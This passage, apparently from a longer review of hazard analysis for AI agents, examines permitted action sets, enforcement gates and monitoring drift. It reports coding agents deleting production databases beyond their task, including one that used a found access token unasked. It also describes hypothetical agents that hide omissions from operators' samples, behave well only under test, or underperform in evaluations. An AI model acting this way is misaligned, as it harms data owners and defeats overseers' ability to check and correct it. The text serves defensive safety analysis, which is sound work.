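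*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. An agent can define functions in earlier turns and only call them in the last one, so checking the last call alone does not reveal what that call will do. The paper's defence trains a component to take the whole history into account before the model chooses its next action. In the paper's tests, this reduced the success rate of such attacks to below 8%, while the strongest competing defence left it at about 20% to 34%. That is a considerable improvement, but a low success rate, like Negri's detection targets, cannot establish the claim about a permitted set.

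A command's effects can also depend on the state of the machine, including which account runs the command, which passwords are on the disk and which servers the machine can reach over the network.

A checker might try to work out the effect of each command before it runs. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, acknowledge that this is impossible in general because it is related to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could determine for every program whether it deletes a certain database. For any program Q that never touches the database, we could build a new program that runs Q and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program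 can do this for every Q.

A checker can still be safe if it rejects every program it cannot clear, but it will also reject many harmless ones.

### Billions of cells and trillions of sequences

Analysts might try to avoid the problem by replacing "run a command" with a list of specific commands. Suppose they settle on 20 actions and find 30 yes-or-no conditions that matter, such as "the command runs on a production system" (one that real users depend on) or "a recent backup exists". The context table then has

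20 × 2³⁰ = 21,474,836,480

cells, or about 21 billion. An engineer who judged one cell per second without a break would need 680 years.

The number of possible sequences grows even faster. With 20 actions there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, sequences of length ten. A realistic set of tools allows many more. AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which researchers test agents, offers 457 different calls (Lia and Dipta, 2026, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*). Even ignoring their arguments, these calls form about 4 × 10²⁶ sequences of length ten.

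Size alone does not make the analysis impossible. The induction used for the train doors checks single steps from a set of safe states, so nobody has to check the sequences one by one. Engineers can also write rules that fill in many cells at once, as Thomas did, and a computer can apply them to 21 billion cells fairly easily.

But the induction works only if each state contains all the history that matters. If the effect of running the tests depends on which files the agent has edited, the state has to record those edits. For a project with 1,000 files, recording only whether each file has been edited gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible states, and this still leaves out what the agent wrote in the files.

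Rules that cover many cells at once have a different weakness, because each of the 21 billion cells stands for countless real situations that may differ.

### When different situations can share a row

As in Thomas's tables, one verdict has to fit every situation in a row. For a situation s, let r(s) be the row that covers it. The table loses nothing if, for any two situations s and t,

r(s) = r(t) ⇒ every action is hazardous in both s and t or in neither

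For the train doors, engineers could defend this condition, because opening them is hazardous at any speed above zero.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a case where the condition fails. Three developers on one team had switched off the requirement to approve each command, and their computers held credentials for production databases. Two of their coding agents deleted tables in production while debugging. Both were scratch tables that a developer had recently created and intended to rebuild, so the deletions did no harm. The paper presents the case as an anonymised illustration, not as evidence of how often such incidents happen.

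A row called "delete a table in production" would cover both a scratch table and the table of customer orders. If engineers mark the whole row as hazardous, agents cannot delete scratch tables, which is legitimate work, but if they mark it as harmless, an agent may delete the orders. The engineers can split the row with the condition "the table is temporary", but the developers' setup had no record of which tables were temporary that could be checked before a command ran.

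An engineer who knows the task in advance can look for such differences and add a condition for each. This is much harder if a user sets the task at run time. Lia and Dipta built a test that shows how much can change around a task. They kept the instruction and the correct result the same but added up to four complications to the simulated world:

- A person other than the user asks the agent to change something the user decided.
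- Text in a record directs the agent to do something unrelated.
- A text suggests a change in an app that the task does not require.
- A change fails with an error that leaves open whether it took effect.

Across 16 models, the average share of tasks completed correctly fell from 69.5% without complications to 31.3% with all of them. Even a strong model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. These results suggest that two situations should not be treated as alike just because they share the same task and tools. However, the figures do not measure permitted sets, and a failed task is not always a hazard.

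The third complication is especially relevant to permissions because the agent can reach every app, but only the user's request determines which ones it should change. A payment that one user wants may therefore be a violation for another. Engineers could add the condition "the request covers this app", but enforcement would then depend again on a component that may misinterpret the request.

The fourth complication is that whether an action is safe can depend on a fact that may be hidden from the enforcement point. For example, repeating a payment after an unclear error is correct if the first attempt failed, but takes the money twice if it succeeded. The two cases look the same until someone checks the account.

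Thomas could argue that his rows were adequate because a train door has a single function. For a coding agent, the same argument would have to cover every request users might make, including requests involving systems that did not exist when the analysts wrote the table.

### How an agent deleted a course platform

Data loss is a common result when coding agents fail. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents with AI agents, including 67 involving coding agents. Data loss was the most common harm among the 72 incidents in the wild, with 32 cases. In 2026, agents under test also acted on real systems outside their authorised scope, and the catalogue includes 30 incidents from vendors' evaluation environments.

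One of the best-documented accidents happened on 26 February 2026. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He ran an online platform for data courses on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a second website there.

Grigorev managed the platform's servers, network and database with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" deletes the resources listed in that file.

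The accident developed in several steps:

1. Grigorev added the new website to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised against this.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of the platform and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
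3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. It began to do so through AWS's own command-line tool.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent could not finish the deletion in the way it had begun and switched to "terraform destroy". It gave the reason that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and did not intervene.

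The state file now listed the course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic backups disappeared too. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see and, about 24 hours later, restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the state file did not list the course platform until the agent unpacked the archive. Before then, the same command would have removed only duplicates.

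### The rule an analyst could have written

An analyst who knew that the agent would manage this platform with Terraform could probably have written the main UCA beforehand: "The agent provides 'terraform destroy' while the state file lists resources that the course platform needs [H-1]." H-1 is the hazard that the owner has no copy from which he can restore the course data. Deleting a production system is one of the first dangers anyone would think of for a command named "destroy".

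The analyst might have missed the unpacking of the archive because it changed only local files, which Grigorev wanted the agent to use. The analyst could apply the guideword "other than" to the state file and see that it could describe a different set of resources, but would first have to include the file in the model.

The context is necessary because the text of the command reveals nothing about what it will delete:

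| State file when the command starts | What "terraform destroy" deletes | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | No |
| The file from the new computer | Duplicates | No |
| The file from the archive | The course platform | Yes |

An enforcement point therefore has to know what the state file contains at the moment the command starts. It also needs to know which of those resources are duplicates. Let D be the set of resources that the command would delete, and N the set that Terraform created by mistake that evening. Then

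the deletion is permitted ⇔ D ⊆ N

The rule would have blocked the command, because D contained the course database and N did not. A program could work out D from the state file and N from a log of what Terraform had created. No component had this task, and both Grigorev and the agent acted on a false belief about D.

The rule is easy to write after the accident, but it fits only that evening's task. The next day, Grigorev might have wanted to retire an old server, which the rule would have forbidden. An analyst who prepared a permitted set for Claude Code in general would have known nothing about the course platform, its state file or the duplicates.

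The deletion removed both the database and the backups Grigorev had relied on. An analyst would also have been tempted to drop the UCA, because a deleted database seems a minor problem if a copy from the previous night exists. Leveson and Thomas's advice to keep a UCA on the list even if a safeguard exists would have been useful here.

### A deletion through another route

A rule for "terraform destroy" protects only against deletions that use this command. In another accident in 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's database by sending a request straight to the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses and could not operate normally for 30 hours.

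The provider, Railway, published its own account. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent had decided a deletion would help fix an unrelated problem, found an access token on the user's computer and used it. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers narrower ones.

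The UCA is again easy to write: "The agent provides a delete request for a volume that holds production data." (A volume is a unit of storage.) But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an enforcement point would have had to look up whether that string belonged to production or to a test system. It would also have had to intercept the request whichever program on the computer sent it, because condition 5 fails if even one route avoids the check.

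A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion requested through the API took effect at once. Computing reports that the request also deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab writes that they only appeared to be unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every method of deletion.

The 48-hour delay changes the system instead of the agent's permissions. In the induction, "scheduled for deletion" can belong to S, the set of states from which the hazard is still avoidable, because someone can cancel the deletion. The agent can then request a deletion with any command without immediately causing the hazard. But the passing of 48 hours is an outside event that takes the system out of S if nobody notices the mistake in time. The protection also covers only deletions at this provider.

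Grigorev made similar changes. He switched on deletion protection, stored backups outside Terraform's control and set up a nightly test that restores the database from a backup. He notes that an explicit command can still remove the deletion protection. If the agent can run that command, the protection only adds a step to a hazardous sequence.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect to Railway through a set of predefined tools, which would reduce the number of actions that analysts have to examine. The claim that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, since an agent could still use a predefined tool on the wrong database.

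### A finite vocabulary and a gate

The strongest reply to these problems is to avoid free-form commands altogether. Bhattarai and Vu, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose that an agent choose from a fixed vocabulary, which they call a finite action calculus. They define it as

F = (A, T, P, σ)

- A is a finite set of action types, such as "send an email".
- T is a system of types for the parameters. For instance, one parameter might have to be a document number.
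- P is a set of policy predicates, conditions that are either true or false. (It is not the P of permitted sequences.)
- σ is a function that takes an action, its parameters and the context and returns "allow" or "deny". It is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same answer.

The language model proposes an action in the fixed vocabulary. A gate, an ordinary program without a language model, then evaluates σ. If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call. The model never calls privileged tools itself.

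Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a research assistant with six action types: search for documents, read one, summarise one, write to memory, send an email, and declassify data (explicitly release it for a less restricted use). If hidden text in a document leads the model to propose an email that contains a secret key, the gate blocks it because the key has a confidentiality label and nobody has declassified it.

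Their theorem states that if a gate implements σ correctly, contains no language model and checks every action, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to be executed that is outside A or for which σ returns "deny". This holds because every action has to pass the gate, the gate lets through only what σ allows, and nothing the model writes can change how σ works.

This is half of what a permitted action set needs. Let E be the set of sequences that can actually take effect, P the set that the rules allow and H the set of hazardous sequences, as before. The theorem establishes that

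E ⊆ P

If a hazard analysis also establishes that P ∩ H = ∅, then E ∩ H = ∅, so the agent can't carry out a hazardous sequence. The theorem doesn't help establish that P ∩ H = ∅, since it also holds for a function σ that allows everything.

Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this limit, describing the theorem as a guarantee about authorisation, not behaviour. They note that a user who is allowed to send emails can still send harmful ones. The Terraform accident shows the difference, because Grigorev owned the platform and had the right to delete it. If "destroy the resources in the state file" had been in the vocabulary, and σ had checked only whether the user had this right, the gate would have let the command through.

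Rules also need to account for sequences of actions. Under one of Bhattarai and Vu's example rules, if the agent's most recent input is untrusted, the gate blocks it from reading confidential data unless the user confirms. If the agent reads an untrusted document and then a trusted one, the rule no longer applies, although the untrusted text may still influence the model. Their ban on emailing confidential content would still apply. A better version of the first rule would check whether the agent has read anything untrusted so far, as Schneider's rule does for files.

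The word "finite" also applies only to the action types. An email's body is free text, so the research assistant still has unlimited possible actions. This matters more for a coding agent, because text in a file can be run as a program. Bhattarai and Vu exclude unbounded, free-form execution and regard this as an advantage of the design. But a vocabulary with the entries "edit a file" and "run the tests" allows such execution without listing it.

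Developers can deal with this by running the tests on an isolated copy of the project, without network access or passwords. Whatever program the agent writes can then damage only the copy. The analysts have to show only that nothing harmful can leave the isolated environment, rather than predict what each program does. This works well for writing and testing code, but the finished code eventually has to leave the environment and run with real data. An agent that manages cloud servers, as Grigorev's did, cannot do its job in isolation.

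Bhattarai and Vu answer the objection that a finite action vocabulary is too restrictive by arguing that every useful deployment restricts the agent somehow, and that developers can add any legitimate action they need. This is convincing for a research assistant with six action types. But for a coding agent, each addition requires someone to anticipate the task, and the main reason to give an agent a command line is to avoid having to anticipate tasks.

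### Permission for one exact action

A more recent proposal, EBL-Core, gives permission for one completely specified action at a time. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Havenlon, sets out EBL-Core's requirements for the last point at which a system can still refuse an action.

In EBL-Core's worked example, a treasury department authorises a transfer of at most 10,000 units of a digital currency to an approved recipient, and the agent proposes to send 7,500. EBL-Core requires the proposal to name the amount, recipient, network and maximum fee, leaving nothing to decide later. A checker then compares the proposal with the original request, two sets of rules and the required evidence, such as proof of the balance and the necessary approvals. If any of this evidence is missing, out of date, contradictory or unclear, the checker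 refuses the proposal.

If the checker approves, the system can issue a single-use grant for this exact transfer. Just before the transfer, the system checks that the proposal, the rules, the evidence and the context have not changed. This check and the transfer must be one indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them. If the agent has replaced the recipient, the grant does not authorize the transfer.

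This would have helped with the Terraform command. "terraform destroy" reads its targets from a state file when it runs, and EBL-Core rejects any action whose target is not fixed beforehand, so the agent would have had to submit a list of the resources to delete. Replacing the state file after the approval would also have invalidated the grant, if the developers had included the file in the context. Someone would still have had to notice the course database in the list. Grigorev might well have done so, since he had stopped the earlier command when he saw a suspiciously long list.

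The method offers less for arbitrary commands, because a proposal has to declare its effects and nobody can work these out reliably from the text of a program. A grant can ensure that the program that runs is the one the checker approved, but the program's effects remain unknown. Wu and colleagues concede that no schema can guarantee that it covers unknown real-world effects. They also list what EBL-Core leaves to others, including whether the structured request captures what the user wanted, whether the evidence is true and whether every action passes through the check.

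Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for financial transfers. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks gave the specified results. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant led to exactly one transfer. These results show that the rules can run as software for one narrow type of action, which is the easier case.

### The cost in usefulness

Neither proposal reports how much useful work an agent can still do. Bhattarai and Vu only set targets for future tests: the gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of harmless actions, and the agent's success rate should fall by less than 10%. Wu and colleagues did not test an agent on tasks. Hong and colleagues measured task completion, but their agents had fixed sets of tools and could not run arbitrary commands.

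The two targets may be hard to meet together for long tasks. Suppose the gate has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless call, independently of the others, and a task takes 40 such calls. The chance that none are blocked in a run is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the success rate can stay high only if the agent usually finds another permitted way to finish.

Developers' behaviour gives some indication of how much human approval slows the work. The team in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* had switched off approvals because they interrupted the work, and the agents became faster as a result. After his accident, Grigorev instead stopped letting his agent run Terraform commands or write files. He now reviews every plan and carries out each deletion himself.

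## A message-monitoring agent that changes after the analysis

An agent that monitors messages may have only two actions, raising a flag or not raising one, so its permitted action set fits on one line, whereas a coding agent has too many actions for analysts to list. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyze a hypothetical monitoring agent in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (STAMP is the accident model on which STPA builds). Several of the hazards they find would not appear in any list of actions, and some arise only because the system has changed since the analysis.

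### The agency's system

In the example, a national intelligence agency suspects several people of planning terrorist attacks. It has legal access to their group chats and uses an AI agent to read them. If the agent detects plans for a bombing, it flags the conversation to a human intelligence officer. The agent can consult the internet, news feeds and other intelligence to understand context and recognise euphemisms. The system stores the unflagged conversations so that people can check samples.

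Barrett and colleagues list one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area (L-1), and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat (H-1). The control structure is a single loop:

| Part of the loop | In the example |
|---|---|
| Controller | The human operators who oversee the system |
| Controlled process | The monitoring itself, including the AI agent and the officers who receive its flags |
| Control actions | Updating the agent or its instructions, adding or excluding terms, adding a second screening of flagged conversations |
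| Feedback | Samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and news of threats from other sources |

Unlike the calendar agent, this agent is part of what people control, so all four UCAs are mistakes by the operators. They might leave an inadequate agent in operation, update it unnecessarily and cause errors elsewhere, act too late, or take it out of service and then wrongly reinstate it.

The analysis covers only the system in operation, not the agent's development. It leaves out regulators, other AI systems and people who deliberately undermine the controls. The initial list of losses doesn't mention innocent people whom the agent flags. One entry in the table of loss scenarios does mention people affected by false alarms, and the operators aim to limit false alarms. If L-1 were the only criterion, an agent that flagged every conversation would look safe until the officers could no longer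 keep up.

### Two actions that are always permitted

The agent may either flag any conversation or leave it unflagged. Barrett and colleagues do not apply the four UCA types to these two choices, but if they did, the most important result would be "The agent does not provide a flag while a conversation contains plans for a bombing [H-1]." Inverting this gives the constraint that the agent must flag every such conversation.

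An enforcement point could apply this constraint only if it could detect which conversations contained such plans. The agency uses the agent because it doesn't know which ones do, and a checker that could detect them would make the agent unnecessary. As with the calendar agent's missing emails, a filter also cannot make the agent act. It could block every decision to leave a conversation unflagged, but the officers would then have to read every conversation.

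A single missed plot is enough to create the hazard, but one missed conversation tells the operators little about its cause. Barrett and colleagues describe several reasons why an agent might miss conversations systematically:

- Its developers trained it to value privacy highly. In operation, it puts privacy before flagging whenever a flag would identify the people involved.
- It learns that certain patterns in the data indicate bomb plots better than the operators' list of terms, and bases its flags on those patterns. The operators notice unflagged conversations that contain the terms and make the agent return to the list, which increases the danger.
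- It picks up misinformation online and concludes that a certain group has no malicious intent, whatever its members write. It stops flagging their conversations and manipulates information so that the operators' samples do not reveal this.

In the first two cases, the operators may see the same thing, a conversation with suspicious terms and no flag. They should correct the agent in the first case but not in the second. The right response depends on the agent's reason for not flagging the conversation, which a permitted action set does not record.

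Whether the agent ignored a conversation to protect privacy depends on what it would have done if the conversation had contained no names. Schneider's result about information leaks also applies here, because a monitor that observes a single run cannot determine what would happen in other possible runs. The operators could investigate by giving the agent copies of the same conversation with and without names, but they have to run this test separately from the enforcement point.

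Sampling can reveal a pattern of omissions, but it may take a long time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent leaves 10,000 conversations a day unflagged, that three of these belong to one plot, and that operators read a random 100. Each conversation has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the operators read at least one of the three that day is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

After 30 days with three such conversations a day, the chance that the operators have sampled at least one is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. They would still have to recognise the plot. If the agent can predict which conversations they will sample, it can behave correctly only in those, and the sample will not reveal the plot. Barrett and colleagues also consider this possibility.

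Permissions can prevent much of this concealment. The agent needs to read chats and submit flags, but it does not need to edit stored chats or know how the operators choose their sample. The agency can withhold both kinds of access and draw the sample only after the agent has made its decisions. These rules make selective flagging easier to detect, but they do not prevent it.

### What the analysis holds fixed

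STPA analysts can list gradual deterioration as a cause of a UCA. But each UCA still refers to the controllers, responsibilities and commands in the control structure, and the analysts judge it by what they believe each part can do.

Barrett and colleagues describe how these beliefs become outdated. An operator adds one keyword to the agent's instructions, and the agent changes its whole approach and becomes less accurate overall. Or the suspects adopt a new code, and the operators keep trusting the agent's earlier results. The agent could also acquire abilities that nobody identified during development.

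*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, since revised) adapts STPA to AI systems, partly to deal with such changes. Its guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), keeps STPA's four steps, but analysts may draw several control structures for one system and let the roles in them change with the context. For example, an AI assistant that supports a decision is a controlled process, but it acts as a controller if an organisation requires staff to follow its output. The intelligence agency's monitoring agent could also become a controller. If officers have to follow up every flag and have no time for anything else, the agent effectively determines what they investigate.

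PHASE also adds a class of loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards, for example through retraining, updates or wider use. Rismani and colleagues write that traditional STPA does not typically consider this source of hazard because analysts apply it to systems with fixed capabilities.

According to the guideline, new capabilities can amount to new control actions. A context table cannot have a row for an action that did not exist when the analysts wrote the table, so condition 2 fails. An enforcement point that refuses everything unlisted will block a new action that needs a new tool, but a new ability can also work through an existing tool. The agency wants the agent to explain its reasoning for each flag, and this explanation is free-form text, like the calendar agent's emails. If the agent became much more persuasive, it could use these explanations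 to steer the officers while only raising flags.

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE on three systems:

| System | Type of AI | Human role | A possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A clinician makes the final decision | The hospital requires clinicians to use the warnings |
| Automatic insulin doses for people with diabetes, in Canada | Reinforcement learning | None in the dosing decision | The system adapts its dosing policy during operation |
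| Text-to-image models for storyboards | Generative models | An artist writes the prompts | The developer retrains or updates the model |

They drew three control diagrams for each of the three systems and found the loss scenarios by brainstorming over every element. The systems are varied, and the insulin system changes while in use, but none of them is an AI agent, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. Brainstorming about future updates also does not show whether analysts can predict what an update will change. PHASE makes analysts more likely to at least ask what an update might change. The guideline also tells them to update the analysis, especially when the control structure changes, but this only works if someone notices that the diagram no longer matches the system.

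### Safeguards that match the deployed model

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* turns the problem of changing capabilities into explicit constraints. The paper analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which its researchers reconstructed from public documents. In one of its hazards, the safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. Three constraints follow:

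- The safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
- If the model exceeds them, the system must detect this and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover.
- If losses have already occurred, the system must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the harm. The model may not resume until the safeguards have passed a validation against the capabilities it has shown.

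A mismatch can arise overnight when the company replaces a model but keeps the monitoring tuned to the old one. It can also develop over months as exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and code changes increase while the review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment seems reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and all weaken control. Several safeguards that should back each other up may then miss the same problem. The paper presents these patterns as candidates, because only the companies have the data to confirm them.

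The first constraint requires someone to know the model's actual capabilities. Barrett and colleagues point out that pre-deployment tests can underestimate them, either because an ability emerges later or because the model deliberately performs below its ability. The safeguards would then be suited to a less capable model than the one deployed.

However, a permission rule can stay in force when the model changes if it does not depend on the model's behavior and the six conditions still hold. Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file requires no assumptions about the program it controls, and the monitor for the robot arm works whatever the main controller does.

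Permissions are more fragile if they depend on what the model can or cannot do. The message-monitoring agent's permissions depend on this because its own judgment is the main safeguard. Permissions can also depend on the model being unable to find a weakness in the enforcement point, and a new model may find one that the old model could not. In the generic company, coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and they are technically capable of trying to modify them. Analysts may have left out a way around the safeguards because it seemed too difficult for the model. If they record that reason, the team knows what to re-examine when a more capable model arrives.

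### Recording assumptions and monitoring them

Supporters of hazard analysis can reply that these problems only show that an analysis needs maintenance. The team can record its assumptions, monitor them, and repeat the analysis when the model, the tools or the users change. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend regular audits to find deterioration and a formal procedure for managing changes.

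In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson proposes a method for choosing what to monitor. Leading indicators are signs that risk is increasing before an accident happens. Leveson considers earlier efforts to find them only partly successful. Most of those efforts rely on quantitative metrics, often from probabilistic risk assessments. Leveson instead derives the indicators from the assumptions behind a particular system's safety, so that each indicator warns that an assumption has become more vulnerable.

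According to slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018), accidents occur when assumptions are wrong from the start or become wrong over time. In the procedure the slides describe, the team identifies the system's vulnerabilities, then the existing controls and the assumptions behind them. It then develops indicators for these assumptions and plans future actions. The table below applies this procedure to the message-monitoring agent. Its entries are illustrative and do not come from the slides or from Barrett and colleagues.

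| Assumption | Indicator | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one the team tested | The model's version or its instructions differ from the record | Keep the old model in operation and test the new one |
| The agent understands the suspects' current language | Another source reveals a plot that the agent saw but did not flag | Have people read more unflagged conversations and look for new terms |
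| Operators have time to read the sample carefully | The number of conversations per operator rises | Add operators or monitor fewer chats |
| The agent treats sampled conversations like all others | A second, secret sample contains more errors than the usual one | Change how operators draw the sample |
| Officers judge each flag for themselves | Officers almost never reject a flag | Show them some conversations without the agent's reasoning |

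For coding agents, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests tracking the share of activity that is monitored, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Tracking these could reveal a gradual weakening of controls that is not obvious from any single decision.

The agency could also plant test conversations that describe invented plots. If the agent flags all n, the operators can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 3/n of such conversations, or about 1% with 300 tests. But the result holds only for plots that resemble the tests, and only while the model stays the same. If the agent can distinguish tests from real chats, it may behave well only in the tests.

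A larger limitation is that teams can only monitor assumptions they have recorded. Suppose the agent reads text, and the suspects switch to voice messages. The model's version stays the same, the operators have no extra work, and the agent still flags every planted text. Unless someone has recorded the assumption that suspects communicate in text, the team has no reason to check whether it is still true.

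Repeating the analysis may not reveal the omission either, because a team that asks the same questions can easily overlook the same hazard again. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that the assumptions HAZOP and other older methods make about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. She is comparing those methods with her own, but any method can have incomplete assumptions.

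### Which changes people notice in time

Even a good indicator can come too late. Let d be the time from a change until someone notices it, r the time from then until the response takes effect, and h the shortest time from the change to a loss. The response comes in time if

d + r < h

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* has a similar constraint, which requires the company to be able to detect and stop dangerous actions faster than the agent can carry them out. In the generic company it describes, people review suspicious activity about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. That is far too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds. It is more than fast enough for a plot that takes weeks to prepare, but only if something alerts the reviewers.

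Changes that the agency makes itself are the easiest to notice. The agency knows about a new model, tool or set of instructions before putting it into service, so d can be zero. The enforcement point can compare the version in use with the version in the analysis and block startup if they differ. EBL-Core applies the same principle to a single action by making a grant invalid if the context changes. However, the version check fails if an outside company hosts the model and updates it under the same name without announcing the change.

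Changes in use are more gradual. The agency may add more chats each month, or officers may begin to rely on flags without checking them. The agency's records would probably show both, but someone has to review them against a limit on how much change is acceptable, which is best set in advance. Barrett and colleagues warn that after a period without accidents, people may conclude that safeguards are unnecessary, even if they have only been lucky.

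The agency may not notice changes among the suspects. If the suspects adopt a new code, the agent stops flagging their conversations, and the operators who read the samples may also think they are harmless. The agency could learn of the plot from another source, but it could also learn of it only from the explosion. Barrett and colleagues add that after operators decide on an update, testing and approval can delay it while suspects continue to adapt. Both d and r may therefore be long, and a new analysis cannot begin until someone has a reason to start it.

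### Permissions while the analysis is out of date

Restricting an agent until the analysis is up to date again is often straightforward. For example, a coding agent could keep its permission to read files but lose its permission to change them. But switching off the message-monitoring agent would create the hazard, because nobody would flag anything. Leaving it running can also be dangerous, so it presents the same problem as the reactor valve.

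If a new model is the reason for the new analysis, the agency could run the old and new models side by side. Either model may raise a flag, but a conversation stays unflagged only if both leave it unflagged. With F₁ for the conversations that the old model flags and F₂ for those that the new one flags, the officers receive

F₁ ∪ F₂

The combined system therefore flags everything the old model would have flagged, but this gives the officers more work. If the old model flags 40 conversations a day and the new one 60, with 30 in common, they have to read 70. This arrangement does not help if the suspects have adopted a code that neither model can detect. The agency would then need more people to read the unflagged conversations.

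Someone also needs the authority to restrict the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that AI companies' public safety documents name someone who can approve temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce a deployment's scope. The documents mention pausing a model or falling back on a weaker, trusted one without saying who decides. The paper acknowledges that the companies may have assigned this responsibility internally.

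A decision to withdraw a permission may also fail to take effect. In one of the paper's loss scenarios, an engineer changes the formal policy, but the agent can still act because it holds a credential from before the change. The enforcement point therefore has to check the current permission at every action, or the credentials have to be short-lived.

Permissions could also expire on a fixed date unless the team renews the analysis, so they would lapse even if nobody noticed a change. With a 30-day expiry period, a permission could stay in force for at most 30 days after an assumption becomes false, provided the renewed analysis finds the error. The team would need a replacement for the message-monitoring agent ready by the expiry date, such as the old model or a team of human readers. A shorter period limits the risk further but requires more frequent analyses, and a team that has to renew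 every week may soon approve the old analysis without reading it.
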